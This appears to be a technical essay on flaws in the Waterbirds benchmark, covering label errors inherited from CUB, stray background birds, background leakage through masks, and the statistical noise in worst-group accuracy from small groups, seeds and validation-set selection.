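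Collections of pictures that models get wrong tend to include mislabelled ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, and estimated that about 36% of its pictures had a wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is also a way of looking for failures, so the label errors in Waterbirds show up there. Mislabelled pictures make up less than 2% of the dataset but 7% of the group that usually determines the score.

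### Errors inherited from CUB

All of this assumes that CUB's species labels are correct, but some are wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate by Van Horn and colleagues that about 4% of the labels are wrong, or roughly 470 of the 11,788 photographs. CUB's makers used workers from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter the photographs. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) quotes Van Horn and colleagues' finding that such workers were much less reliable than amateur naturalists at identifying birds.

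Anderson and colleagues obtained the corrected labels and made a cleaned version, CUB++. They dropped 119 training and 133 test photographs because the bird did not belong to any of CUB's 200 species. Every method they tried was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on the cleaned version.

That improvement is for naming the exact species, and we shouldn't expect the same for Waterbirds. People confuse birds that look alike, and these are usually either all landbirds or all waterbirds. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a "summer tanager" with black wings that must be a scarlet tanager, and two doubtful photographs of red-headed woodpeckers. Both tanager species are landbirds. Gulls are hard to tell apart, so they may well have more label errors than most birds in CUB, but a slaty-backed gull labelled as a western gull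 is still a waterbird.

If 4% of the birds with a waterbird species name were really other species, picked at random from the rest of CUB, about four-fifths of those would be landbirds, and about 3% of the waterbird labels would be wrong. This is a rough upper limit. The real figure is probably well below 1%, because the confusions are not random. Even the upper limit is less than half of the 7% that the three misclassified species contribute. Anyone with the corrected CUB labels could replace this estimate with an exact count, except for the 252 birds outside the 200 species, which would have to be classified separately.

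*GIST* (2023), a paper on generating text descriptions of images, found that some CUB photographs show two species, so no single species label is correct for them. The bird that appears in the Waterbirds image depends on which one the mask covers.

### Birds on the borderline

Some labels follow the makers' rule but are debatable. CUB has five species of kingfisher, and Waterbirds labels them all as landbirds, although the belted kingfisher lives beside water and dives into it for fish. The marsh wren, the seaside sparrow and the two waterthrushes, which feed along streams, are also labelled as landbirds. Frigatebirds are labelled as waterbirds, though they seldom settle on the water.

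Ornithologists and wildlife agencies do not use one fixed definition of "waterbird" either. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Waterbirds* includes seabirds, coastal birds, wading birds and wetland birds, and places loons and some grebes among the marsh birds. Sagawa and colleagues put loons and grebes under waterfowl. Loons and grebes are waterbirds under both schemes, but a definition that includes "wetland birds" could easily include a marsh wren.

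Labelling kingfishers as landbirds matters little for a network trained on the labels, because the labels are consistent and the network can learn them. It matters more for a vision-language model, because the model's answer may depend on how the question is worded. Wang and colleagues use several wordings, including whether the bird "primarily inhabit[s] aquatic environments" and whether it is "adapted for life in water or on land". For a belted kingfisher, the right answer is arguably "water" to the first question and "land" to the second. CUB has nearly 300 photographs of the five kingfisher species, more than of the three mislabelled species combined, so a researcher testing such a model should probably report the kingfisher results separately or state the dataset makers' rule in the prompt.

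## Extra birds in the backgrounds and traces of the original photographs

You can find the wrong labels in Waterbirds by reading a list of species names, but two other faults are visible only in the images. Some background scenes already contained birds when the makers pasted in another, and some cut-out birds still have pieces of their original photographs attached.

### Birds already in the scenes

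A photograph in Places can be labelled as an ocean or a lake even if it contains gulls or ducks. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that, as a result, some Waterbirds pictures show more than one bird, and a picture labelled "landbird" may also contain a waterbird. They removed such pictures by hand.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't say in their paper how many pictures they removed, and on the code page they mention only "some label and image noise" in the original. The number should be 11,788 minus the size of their corrected copy, since correcting a label leaves the picture in the dataset. It would still not show how many backgrounds contain birds, because they don't explain whether they removed every picture with a second bird or only those where the second bird contradicts the label.

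The extra birds are probably much more common on water backgrounds. Gulls and ducks sit in plain view on open water, while most forest birds are small and hidden by leaves. The extra birds in an ocean or lake scene are mostly waterbirds, so they match the label only when the pasted bird is a waterbird.

This would affect the groups unevenly. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the water scenes and 0.5% of the forest scenes contain a visible bird, and that all the birds in the forest scenes are landbirds.

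| Group | Extra bird agrees with the label? | Training pictures affected | Test pictures affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | No | 9 of 184 | 113 of 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | No | 0 of 56 | 3 of 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | Yes | 53 of 1,057 | 32 of 642 |
| Landbirds on land | Yes | 17 of 3,498 | 11 of 2,255 |

In the test set, 113 images of landbirds on water have two defensible answers because the background also contains a waterbird, such as a gull. A classifier that answers "waterbird" for these images loses up to five percentage points of accuracy on the landbirds-on-water group. Its mistakes would look like reliance on the background, even though it has recognized a real waterbird.

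The training pictures have a similar problem. In this example, 62 of the water scenes have a waterbird in the background. Of these, 53 have the label "waterbird", so a network could learn to predict that label from a small gull in the distance instead of from the pasted bird. The other nine have the label "landbird" despite the waterbird in the background, which spoils nine of the 184 examples that are supposed to teach the network to ignore the water.

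The extra birds would hardly affect waterbirds on land. This is often the worst group, so they may leave many published worst-group scores unchanged. They matter more when a method does so well on waterbirds on land that landbirds on water becomes its worst group.

The real effect could be smaller than the example suggests. The pasted bird may cover the one in the background, and many extra birds must be tiny. Networks often take images scaled to 224 pixels on each side, so a gull that spans 2% of the width would be four or five pixels wide.

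Nobody appears to have published a count of the extra birds by group. A bird detector could produce one by searching each picture outside the mask, much as *ContextShift* checked its backgrounds for objects. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reported a higher worst-group score for ordinary training on their corrected copy, but they also fixed the labels, so the contribution of the extra birds is unknown.

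People who download the dataset may never hear of the problem. The card for the copy on Hugging Face has a section on bias, risks and limitations, but it mentions no faults in the images and refers readers to the original paper, which was published before the problem was discovered.

### Who made the masks

The origin of CUB's masks is hard to trace. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how the other annotations were made. For every photograph, five Mechanical Turk workers marked the positions of 15 body parts. Workers also drew a box around the bird and answered questions about its colours, patterns and shape. The report does not mention masks, and Caltech does not list them among the annotations on the dataset's page.

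Alshami and colleagues credit the masks to Ryan Farrell and cite a record from 2022. The masks must be older than that, since the makers of Waterbirds used masks in 2019 and *Mask-CNN* (2016) used the ones supplied with CUB to score a network that separates birds from their surroundings. None of these accounts explains how many people outlined each bird, what tool they used, or what they did when a branch crossed in front of it. CUB's smaller predecessor, *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, came with "a rough bird segmentation", but we can't infer from that how rough the later masks are.

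Hand-drawn masks are usually imprecise. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, is the best-studied case. Its annotators clicked points around each object, and straight lines between the points formed the outline. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) reports that COCO's masks generally have coarse boundaries. It also reports that when something blocks the view of an object, some outlines run across the obstruction and others go around it.

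*Sfumato Supervision* (2024) measured the imprecision by comparing COCO masks with higher-quality outlines of the same objects from a second set of annotations. Its boundary score measures how well two masks agree in a narrow band along the outline, with 1 for perfect agreement. Of 57,962 pairs, 47% scored below 0.75. CUB's masks may well be better, because most of its photographs show one large bird, and the COCO masks were more accurate for large objects.

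Birds have thin parts that are hard to outline at any size. The network in *Mask-CNN* had trouble with claws and beaks. Those errors were in the network's masks, not CUB's, but a person outlining a heron with a limited number of clicks faces the same difficulty, and the easy solution is to include the gap between its legs.

*CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) checked its automatically generated masks before using them to change backgrounds. It compared a sample of them with 400 hand-drawn masks and left animals without an acceptable mask out of the main evaluation. Many of the rejected masks came from difficult photographs, such as those with several animals or something in front of the animal. Waterbirds has a composite for every photograph in CUB, so its makers cannot have left out photographs with poor masks.

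### How the old background gets through

Even an accurate mask lets some of the old background through, because a pixel on the bird's outline usually mixes bird and background. Let α be the bird's share of such a pixel, *F* the colour of the bird, and *O* the colour of the old background. The pixel in the original photograph is then $\alpha F + (1-\alpha)O$. Put into the pasting formula, with mask value *M* and new scene colour *S*, this becomes

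$$C = M\big[\alpha F + (1-\alpha)\,O\big] + (1-M)\,S$$

The old background's share of the new pixel is therefore $M(1-\alpha)$.

| Position of the pixel | Bird's share α | Mask value *M* | Old background's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside the bird | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| On the outline, accurate soft mask | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| On the outline, hard mask that keeps the pixel | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Just outside the bird, loose hard mask | 0 | 1 | 100% |

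Alshami and colleagues call CUB's masks binary (0 or 1 everywhere), which suggests hard edges, though they may have converted softer ones. Even a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1 along the edge, can leave up to a quarter of the original background's colour in the bird's outline. Avoiding this requires estimating the bird's own colour at each edge pixel before pasting, a step the makers of Waterbirds don't describe.

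Pixels outside the bird matter more than those on the outline. A bird that fills an ellipse 200 pixels long and 100 pixels high covers about 15,700 pixels. A mask two pixels too wide all the way round adds about 980 pixels that show only the old background, or 6% of the bird's area. Shrinking a 500-pixel picture to 224 pixels makes this strip less than one pixel wide, but its colour still mixes into the edge of the bird.

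### What the cut-out can reveal

A thin rim of blue or grey suggests sky or open water, and a rim of green or brown suggests vegetation. These colours are informative because the type of bird is correlated with its surroundings in the original photographs. *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence* (2025) tests a method that assumes objects and backgrounds are independent, and acknowledges that this assumption probably fails on CUB for birds with different habitats.

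Larger objects from the original photograph can also end up in the new picture. Wah and colleagues note that branches partly hide some perched birds. A piece of the branch is copied if the mask includes it, and the bird has a branch-shaped gap if the mask leaves it out. Either way, the picture shows that the bird was in a tree or bush, which makes it more likely to be a landbird.

A tighter mask would not remove every trace of the original photograph. A duck photographed while swimming has no visible legs, and its body ends in a nearly straight line where it met the water. Even a perfect mask keeps that line, so the duck's outline still suggests water against a bamboo forest background.

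The bird's own pixels also depend on where it was photographed. Light reflected from the sea can brighten a gull's underside, while leaves can cast green light and patchy shadows on a thrush. Photographers often can't get close to seabirds, so the birds can look small, slightly blurred or grainy. Even the small size may remain after the bird is pasted onto a new background.

Pose is harder to classify. Albatrosses typically glide with outstretched wings and woodpeckers typically cling upright to trunks, so a person might reasonably use either pose to identify the bird. Missing legs, however, depend on whether water hid them in the original photograph, not on the bird.

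All these traces indicate the bird's original habitat, whatever the new background is, so they tend to agree with the label in all four groups, in both the training and test sets. If a waterbird pasted onto a forest still has a rim of sea around it from the original photograph, that rim is evidence for the correct label even though the forest is evidence for the wrong one.

Leakage would thus raise worst-group accuracy. Suppose 80% of the birds of each type had traces of their expected habitat, the rest had traces of the other habitat, and a classifier used only these traces. It would score about 80% in every group, 20 points above the worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' standard ERM network. Real traces are surely fainter, and a network can combine them with the bird's shape and plumage.

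Group DRO and similar methods may make a network more likely to use the traces. They penalize high losses on the minority groups, so they favour any feature that predicts the label in all four groups, including both the bird itself and a rim of its old background. A high worst-group score would still show that the network doesn't depend much on the new background, but it would be weaker evidence that the network has learned to recognize waterbirds.

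### Whether classifiers use these traces

It is unclear whether anyone has tested Waterbirds directly for traces of the original photographs. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues do not include them among the faults they corrected. Alshami and colleagues come closer by comparing CUB's masks with heat maps of the parts of a picture that influenced a network's answer. For ConvNeXt-tiny trained on the 95% version, 68% of the heat fell inside the mask.

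This score cannot detect leakage, because it counts a strip of sky from the original photograph as part of the bird if the strip falls inside a loose mask. A network that relied on that strip would be scored as if it had relied on the bird. The heat maps may also be too coarse. In its last stage, ConvNeXt-tiny divides a 224-pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each about 32 pixels wide, so a map on that grid cannot separate a wing from the two pixels of sea beside it.

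The nearest controlled evidence comes from *Noise or Signal*, in which Xiao and colleagues moved ImageNet objects onto other backgrounds. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reproduce its results for ResNet-50:

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 89.8% |
| Object alone, background removed | 85.6% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |

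The network could classify most objects without their backgrounds (85.6%), though "the object" here means whatever was inside the mask, including any rim. The bottom row is more useful because any traces of the old background in those pictures still agreed with the object's class. Accuracy was still 14 points lower than with a new background from the same class, so any traces were far too weak to make up for a misleading background.

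The effect could still be larger in Waterbirds. A network trained on ordinary photographs gains little from using a thin rim, because the whole background contains the same information. In Waterbirds, the rim is one of the few features that stay reliable when the new background doesn't match the bird, and the network trains on thousands of pictures that may have such a rim.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* gives some indirect evidence on this point. The researchers trained a network on Waterbirds without any minority-group pictures, after cutting out the birds again and pasting them onto backgrounds from both classes. They used a second network to find the birds patch by patch, so the cut-outs probably included strips of the surrounding water or forest. In this training set, the strips always matched the label. A network that relied on them should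 have done badly on test pictures where the scenery next to the bird was misleading, but the trained network's worst-group accuracy was about 92%.

So the network apparently relied more on the bird than on the strip of scenery when both predicted the label. But it may have responded differently to a thin rim than to a strip with blocky edges. The experiment also can't show whether the network used clues inside the original cut-out, such as lighting or a flat waterline, because they would have helped it on the test pictures too.

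Three further tests would give a clearer answer, and none needs new photographs:

- Black out a box around the bird in each original CUB photograph, then train a classifier to predict the bird type from what remains. This would show how much the old surroundings reveal, which limits how much a rim of them could reveal.
- Train a classifier on white silhouettes against black. This would show how much the outline reveals, though it would mix the bird's natural shape with gaps and waterlines.
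- Shrink each mask by two or three pixels, paste the birds onto the same backgrounds again, and compare the scores. A large drop for waterbirds on land would suggest that the rim matters, provided that a control with the rim repainted in the bird's own colours did not show the same drop. Without the control, the loss of beaks and legs could explain the result.

The original photographs can also influence a network through its earlier training. Caltech warns that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of CUB's test photographs. Alshami and colleagues started all their networks from ImageNet training, as researchers commonly do. That training may have included a photograph of a Waterbirds test duck on its original lake, which could make the bird easier to recognize on any background. This should matter less when comparing methods that start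 from the same pretrained network.

### Birds that do not fit their surroundings

Pasting also produces unrealistic images. A wren photographed at close range may look as tall as the trees behind it. Sunlight may hit the bird from the left and the forest from the right. Perched birds appear over open water with no perch, and birds on a lake have no reflection. A sharp bird in front of a blurred scene can look obviously pasted on.

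These oddities should not matter much when researchers compare training methods. The makers replaced the background in every picture, so both common and rare groups contain badly matched birds, and an artificial look does not predict the label. Crude composites also seem to do little harm during training. In the background-swapping experiments, the researchers had to fill the hole each cut-out bird left in its old scene, and scrambled pixels or a constant colour worked almost as well as a program that paints in plausible scenery.

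*SpurLens* cautions that multimodal models may make mistakes on Waterbirds because the synthetic images are unlike their training data, rather than because the background misleads them. But a general difficulty with pasted pictures would not explain the gap in accuracy between helpful and misleading backgrounds, since both kinds of picture are composites.

But some of the pictures are stranger than others. A swimming duck looks plausible on a lake but absurd in a bamboo forest, so some of the gap could come from scenes that make no physical sense. For the same reason, the 70.6% worst-group accuracy reported for Qwen3-VL-Thinking in the background-swapping study is not a good estimate of how the model would do on real photographs of waterbirds on land. Testing it on the original photographs of the same birds would at least show which ones it can recognize in an ordinary picture.

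Changing the type of background is another way to test how much the particular scenes matter. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land. The researchers expected it to be as valid a benchmark as the original. Neither kind of scene is an obvious home for waterbirds, so Citybirds should have fewer stray gulls and ducks concentrated in one half of its backgrounds. But if it uses the same cut-outs, it has the same rims, branches and missing legs.

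## How small groups make worst-group accuracy unstable

Waterbirds on land is usually the group with the lowest accuracy, and it is also the smallest, with 56 training pictures, 133 validation pictures and 642 test pictures. Worst-group accuracy would therefore vary by chance even if every label and mask were perfect. The test pictures are only a sample of those a classifier might be given, and taking the lowest of several accuracies tends to select a group whose score is low partly by chance. What a network learns about this group also depends on which 56 pictures it is trained on and on random choices during training.

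### The error from sampling 642 birds

Suppose a classifier would be right about a fraction *p* of all possible pictures of waterbirds on land, and we test it on *n* of them. Its score will differ from *p* by chance, and the typical size of the difference is the *standard error*:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The score falls within two standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90%, the formula gives these values:

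| Pictures of waterbirds on land | *n* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 642 | 1.2 points |
| Validation set | 133 | 2.6 points |
| Test set, if it had kept the 95/5 proportions | 64 | 3.8 points |
| Validation set, if it had kept the 95/5 proportions | 13 | 8.3 points |

The last two rows support Sagawa and colleagues' reason for balancing the backgrounds. Balancing cut the standard error to less than a third of what it would have been. This addresses the measurement problem well, although a standard error of 2.6 points is still large for a validation set. It does not change the training set, where the smallest group still has only 56 pictures.

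Their main comparison includes ERM, group DRO and upweighting, which draws training pictures from each of the four groups equally often. They searched a wider range of settings than in their other experiments, so the scores differ slightly from those quoted earlier.

| Method | Adjusted average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% (0.2) | 63.7% (1.9) |
| Upweighting | 95.1% (0.3) | 88.0% (1.3) |
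| Group DRO | 93.5% (0.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Those for worst-group accuracy match the formula with *n* = 642, which suggests that the worst group was a waterbird group in all three rows. Each row describes a single trained network, so the standard errors measure only the uncertainty from the choice of test pictures and not how much results would vary between training runs.

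Group DRO's lead over ERM is 27.7 points, or about 13 standard errors, and no plausible amount of bad luck could produce it. Its lead over upweighting is 3.4 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

The lead is therefore about two standard errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 7 points. The evidence is weaker on CelebA, where group DRO leads upweighting by 5.6 points with a standard error of 3.6. On MultiNLI the lead is 12.9 points, about six standard errors, so the evidence that group DRO beats upweighting comes mostly from that dataset. Sagawa and colleagues write only that group DRO "slightly" outperforms upweighting on the two image datasets.

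### Comparing two networks on the same pictures

Treating the results as independent wastes information, because both networks classified the same test pictures. Some of those pictures are hard for any network, for example because the bird is tiny or the label is wrong. If a test set happens to contain many hard pictures, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes.

A paired test uses only the pictures on which the networks disagree. Let *u* be the number that only group DRO got right and *v* the number that only upweighting got right. The lead is (*u* − *v*)/*n*, and its standard error is

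$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u + v - \frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

If waterbirds on land was the worst group for both networks, upweighting made about 77 errors and group DRO about 55. The difference is 22 pictures however many errors they have in common, but the standard error depends on the overlap:

| Errors in common | Only upweighting wrong | Only group DRO wrong | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
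|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (expected if independent) | 70 | 48 | 1.7 points | 2.0 |
| 30 | 47 | 25 | 1.3 points | 2.6 |
| 50 | 27 | 5 | 0.9 points | 3.9 |

Sagawa and colleagues don't report the overlap. It is probably well above 7, since the networks had the same architecture and training pictures, and some of the same 45 or so mislabelled birds may have counted as errors for both. For these two networks, the lead over upweighting is therefore probably more secure than the published standard errors suggest.

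Later researchers could run paired tests too. *Just Train Twice*, for instance, kept the original division into training, validation and test pictures. But a paired test needs each network's answer to every picture, not just a table of accuracies. It also needs both networks to have the same worst group. If one does worst on waterbirds on land and the other on waterbirds on water, the two scores come from different pictures. In that case, a researcher can resample the test pictures within each group many times, recalculate both worst-group accuracies each time, and see how much the difference varies.

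### Why the minimum is too low on average

If a classifier is equally accurate on waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, one group will still score a little higher than the other on a finite test set, and worst-group accuracy is the lower score. Measured worst-group accuracy is therefore too low on average, even though each group's measured accuracy is right on average.

The size of this bias is easy to work out for two groups with the same true accuracy *p* and the same standard error σ. The lower of two numbers is their mean minus half the gap between them. The mean of the two accuracies is *p* on average, and the average gap between two independent, normally distributed estimates is 2σ/√π. So

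$$\mathbb{E}[\min(A_1, A_2)] = p - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx p - 0.56\,\sigma$$

The bias grows if more groups are equally good, and shrinks quickly if one is clearly the worst. These are approximate values for accuracies around 90%:

| True accuracies | Bias on the test set | Bias on the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| The two waterbird groups equal, landbirds much higher | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
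| All four groups equal | 1.0 point | 2.1 points |
| One waterbird group 2 points below the other, landbirds much higher | 0.1 points | 0.7 points |

The bias counts against methods that even out accuracy across the groups. An ERM network does much worse on one group than on the rest, so its worst-group accuracy is that group's accuracy and has almost no bias. Group DRO can bring the groups' accuracies close together. When Sagawa and colleagues varied the strength of the term that gives small groups more weight, the four accuracies were about equal at the setting with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Taking the minimum of four similar accuracies may lower such a network's test result by up to one percentage point. This loss is negligible in a comparison with ERM, but as large as many of the differences between methods that work well.

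*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes a related problem in fairness audits. Common measures of the disparity between groups are statistically biased, particularly when some groups are small, because they count chance differences as real ones. The paper proposes a corrected estimator and warns against using the bootstrap, a standard resampling method, without such a correction. The same warning applies to the resampling test described above, which shows how much worst-group accuracy varies but does not remove the bias that comes from taking the minimum across groups.

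### Choosing a network with 133 pictures

Researchers typically train many networks and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The worst group is usually waterbirds on land, which has 133 validation images.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and trained on Waterbirds for 360 passes through the data. They chose both the combination and the stopping point by validation accuracy, so each method had up to 18,000 candidate networks, not counting repeated runs. Accuracy on a group of 133 pictures can take only 134 values, so many candidates must tie or differ by a single picture.

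Choosing the highest of many noisy scores biases the result upward, the opposite of taking the minimum over groups. Suppose that ten networks all have a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land, and that their validation errors are independent. The best of the ten will score about 94% on average, by luck. In practice the errors are strongly correlated, because every network is tested on the same 133 birds. If four-fifths of the variance comes from the choice of birds and affects all the networks alike, the best score will average about 91.8%.

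This optimism affects the validation score but not the chosen network's test score, as long as nobody used the test set to make the choice. But the choice is still unreliable. If one setting has a true accuracy of 92% and another has 90%, and the errors in their validation scores are independent, the worse setting will have the higher validation score in more than a quarter of cases. The researcher then reports a test score about two points lower, and a reader may attribute the loss to the method.

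In Idrissi and colleagues' results, the group DRO settings with the best validation score had an average test accuracy of 87.1%, while another combination in the top five had 88.2%. The score for the chosen settings varied by several points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some methods depend on the choice more than others. Across Idrissi and colleagues' five best combinations for each method, worst-group test accuracy ranged from 79.4% to 85.6% for ERM and from 86.4% to 88.2% for group DRO. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) examined Learning to Split, a method that infers the groups automatically, by varying only how long it waits before stopping and what proportion of the data it assumes to be in each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varied by as much as 7 points in either direction.

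How much does a small validation set cost in practice? *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) includes a direct test, in which the researchers tuned their method on progressively smaller parts of the validation set:

| Share of the validation set | Approximate number of waterbirds on land | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 133 | 89.8% |
| 20% | 27 | 89.1% |
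| 10% | 13 | 88.4% |
| 5% | 7 | 86.2% |

The counts in the middle column assume that each part kept the proportions of the whole. Choosing settings with about 13 pictures, the number an unbalanced validation set would have contained, lowered the test score by a surprisingly small 1.4 points. Neighbouring rows differ by less than the uncertainty in the test scores, so the exact shape of the decline is unreliable, but noise in the selection seems to lower the score by a point or so, not tens of points. This may be because the method had few bad settings to choose from.

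This method does not need group labels for tuning. It did better when the researchers tuned it on the full validation set without group labels than on the smaller labelled parts. The methods that Idrissi and colleagues tested depended far more on group labels. When they chose networks by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group test accuracy averaged over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a network than for training it. On Waterbirds, that choice depends heavily on 133 validation pictures.

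### Learning from 56 pictures

The network learns to recognize waterbirds on land (forest) backgrounds from only 56 training pictures. These are about 5% of the waterbird training pictures, which cover 46 species with about 24 pictures each. If the makers assigned backgrounds at random, about 13 of the 46 species have no training picture on land.

Networks fit these few examples easily but don't generalize well from them. In Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO network with a strong penalty on large parameter values, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training. The network's worst-group test accuracy was 84.6%, so it apparently classified all 56 training pictures correctly. For the largest group, landbirds on land, the gap between training and test accuracy was only 1.0 point. The makers added the extra term for small groups to make up for their larger gap.

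A different set of 56 birds would presumably have given a different result. *Fair Comparison* (2021), a study of variation in fine-grained image classification, reports that the accuracy of networks trained on one to ten bird photographs per species could differ by several points from one trial to the next. The spread was much narrower at ten photographs than at one, though it did not shrink steadily in between.

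The mix of species in a small group also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix within a minority group on Waterbirds, and most existing methods had notably lower worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method held up better. These results suggest that a score on Waterbirds depends partly on which birds the script that built it happened to place on forest backgrounds, but they don't measure the size of that effect on the standard dataset. Someone could measure it by running the script with ten different random seeds and training the same method on each copy.

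### How much scores vary between seeds

Most researchers measure something narrower. They train on the same pictures several times with different random seeds, which changes the order of the pictures and the starting values of the network's last layer. Idrissi and colleagues did this five times for every combination of settings. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the chosen settings, and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread between runs:

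| Method | Training pictures | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4,795 | 85.5% | 1.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 4,795 | 85.6% | 0.2 |
| Reweighting by class | 4,795 | 86.1% | 0.7 |
| Subsampling by class | 2,226 | 82.4% | 1.7 |
| Reweighting by group | 4,795 | 87.6% | 1.6 |
| Subsampling by group | 224 | 89.1% | 1.1 |
| Group DRO | 4,795 | 87.1% | 3.4 |

The ERM score is more than 20 points higher than the one in Sagawa and colleagues' table. The gap must come from differences between the two papers' procedures, not from chance.

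For comparison, Picard found a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with 50 seeds, as cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). Most spreads on Waterbirds are about ten times as large or more.

A spread of about one point could arise by chance even if every seed produced an equally good network. If each of the 642 test pictures independently had a 90% chance of being classified correctly, the standard deviation would be 1.2 points. The same paper also cites Jordan, who found that seeds that did better on one set of test pictures did no better, on average, on a second set. Reporting only the best seed's score would therefore mostly reward luck.

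Group DRO's variation of 3.4 points is too large to come from chance alone, so some runs probably produced worse models than others. One possible reason is when training stopped. Idrissi and colleagues found that the accuracy of group DRO and of reweighting peaked early and then declined. Their best settings stopped after an average of 6 passes through the data for group DRO and 3 for reweighting by group, out of a possible 360. If the peak is brief, choosing the stopping point by a noisy validation score can easily miss it.

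The standard deviations are rough estimates, because five runs are too few to measure variation well. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 1.1 from five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.7 to 3.2. With three runs the uncertainty is far greater. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), which studies another small image dataset, reports a measure whose standard deviation was 0.0030 over the first three seeds and 0.0245 over all five. The 0.2 for Just Train Twice is probably also low by chance.

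Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on Waterbirds between the methods that use group labels in training. Subsampling by group scores 2.0 points higher than group DRO in the table, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.6, counting only variation between runs.

### Balancing by discarding pictures

Subsampling by group means discarding pictures at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 56 pictures in each group, for a total of 224, less than 5% of the training set. In this subset the background does not predict the type of bird. Training on it gave the highest average in the table, and the score stayed stable through long training runs, so the choice of stopping point matters less.

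The spread was only 1.1 points even though each run drew new pictures from the three larger groups, so the results don't seem to depend much on which pictures from those groups a network is trained on. The 56 waterbirds on land were the same in every run, so this experiment cannot show how much the results depend on them.

Subsampling by class keeps ten times as many pictures as subsampling by group but does much worse. It cuts the landbirds to 1,113 to match the number of waterbirds, and ignores the backgrounds. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it may perform poorly because it can leave out the worst group altogether, but it discards only landbirds, so it cannot leave out waterbirds on land. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give a better explanation for Waterbirds, which is that landbirds on water are already rare and cutting the landbirds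 to less than a third removes most of that group.

On average, subsampling by class keeps about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, so both it and subsampling by group keep about 56 pictures in each minority group. But subsampling by class also keeps about 1,057 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water, so the background still predicts the bird 95% of the time. Adding two thousand pictures that follow the correlation lowered the average worst-group accuracy by 6.7 points.

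*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) answers its title question mathematically for linear classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin. The most extreme examples determine where the boundary falls, and a large group has more extreme examples than a small one. If extreme examples are fairly common, the large groups push the boundary towards the small ones, and cutting every group to the same size corrects this. It is uncertain whether the same mechanism operates in ResNet-50.

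LaBonte and colleagues found that a compromise between subsampling and reweighting by class worked better on Waterbirds than either method. It discards some landbirds, but not enough to equalize the classes, then draws waterbirds more often to make up the difference. They used three seeds and trained without early stopping, so their result does not depend on using the validation set to choose a stopping point.

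A training set of 224 pictures, small enough to look through in a few minutes, produced the highest score in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues. They conclude from this that either the tasks are too easy or reweighting makes poor use of the rest of the data. The networks had already learned from ImageNet, so they probably needed only a few examples to connect features they could already detect with the two labels.

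### What it takes to resolve one point

Waterbirds can separate good methods from bad ones. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* gives an average worst-group accuracy of 78.4% for the methods in a large published comparison, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points between methods, which is several times the noise in any one score. But the comparison includes 22 methods, so with a spread of this size, neighbours in the ranking will be only about one point apart on average.

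A single seed can be enough to show a large improvement, but not an improvement of one point. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports an improvement from 57.3% to 80.8% on Waterbirds and acknowledges that the result comes from a single seed. Even if both scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across seeds, a gap of 23.5 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

Suppose we want to show that a network with a true accuracy of 91% on waterbirds on land is better than one with 90%. The table gives the number of test pictures needed for a one-point lead to equal two standard errors, and the larger number needed to have an 80% chance of detecting it:

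| Comparison | Two standard errors | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent results | 6,900 | 13,500 |
| Paired, networks disagree on 10% of pictures | 4,000 | 7,800 |
| Paired, networks disagree on 5% of pictures | 2,000 | 3,900 |

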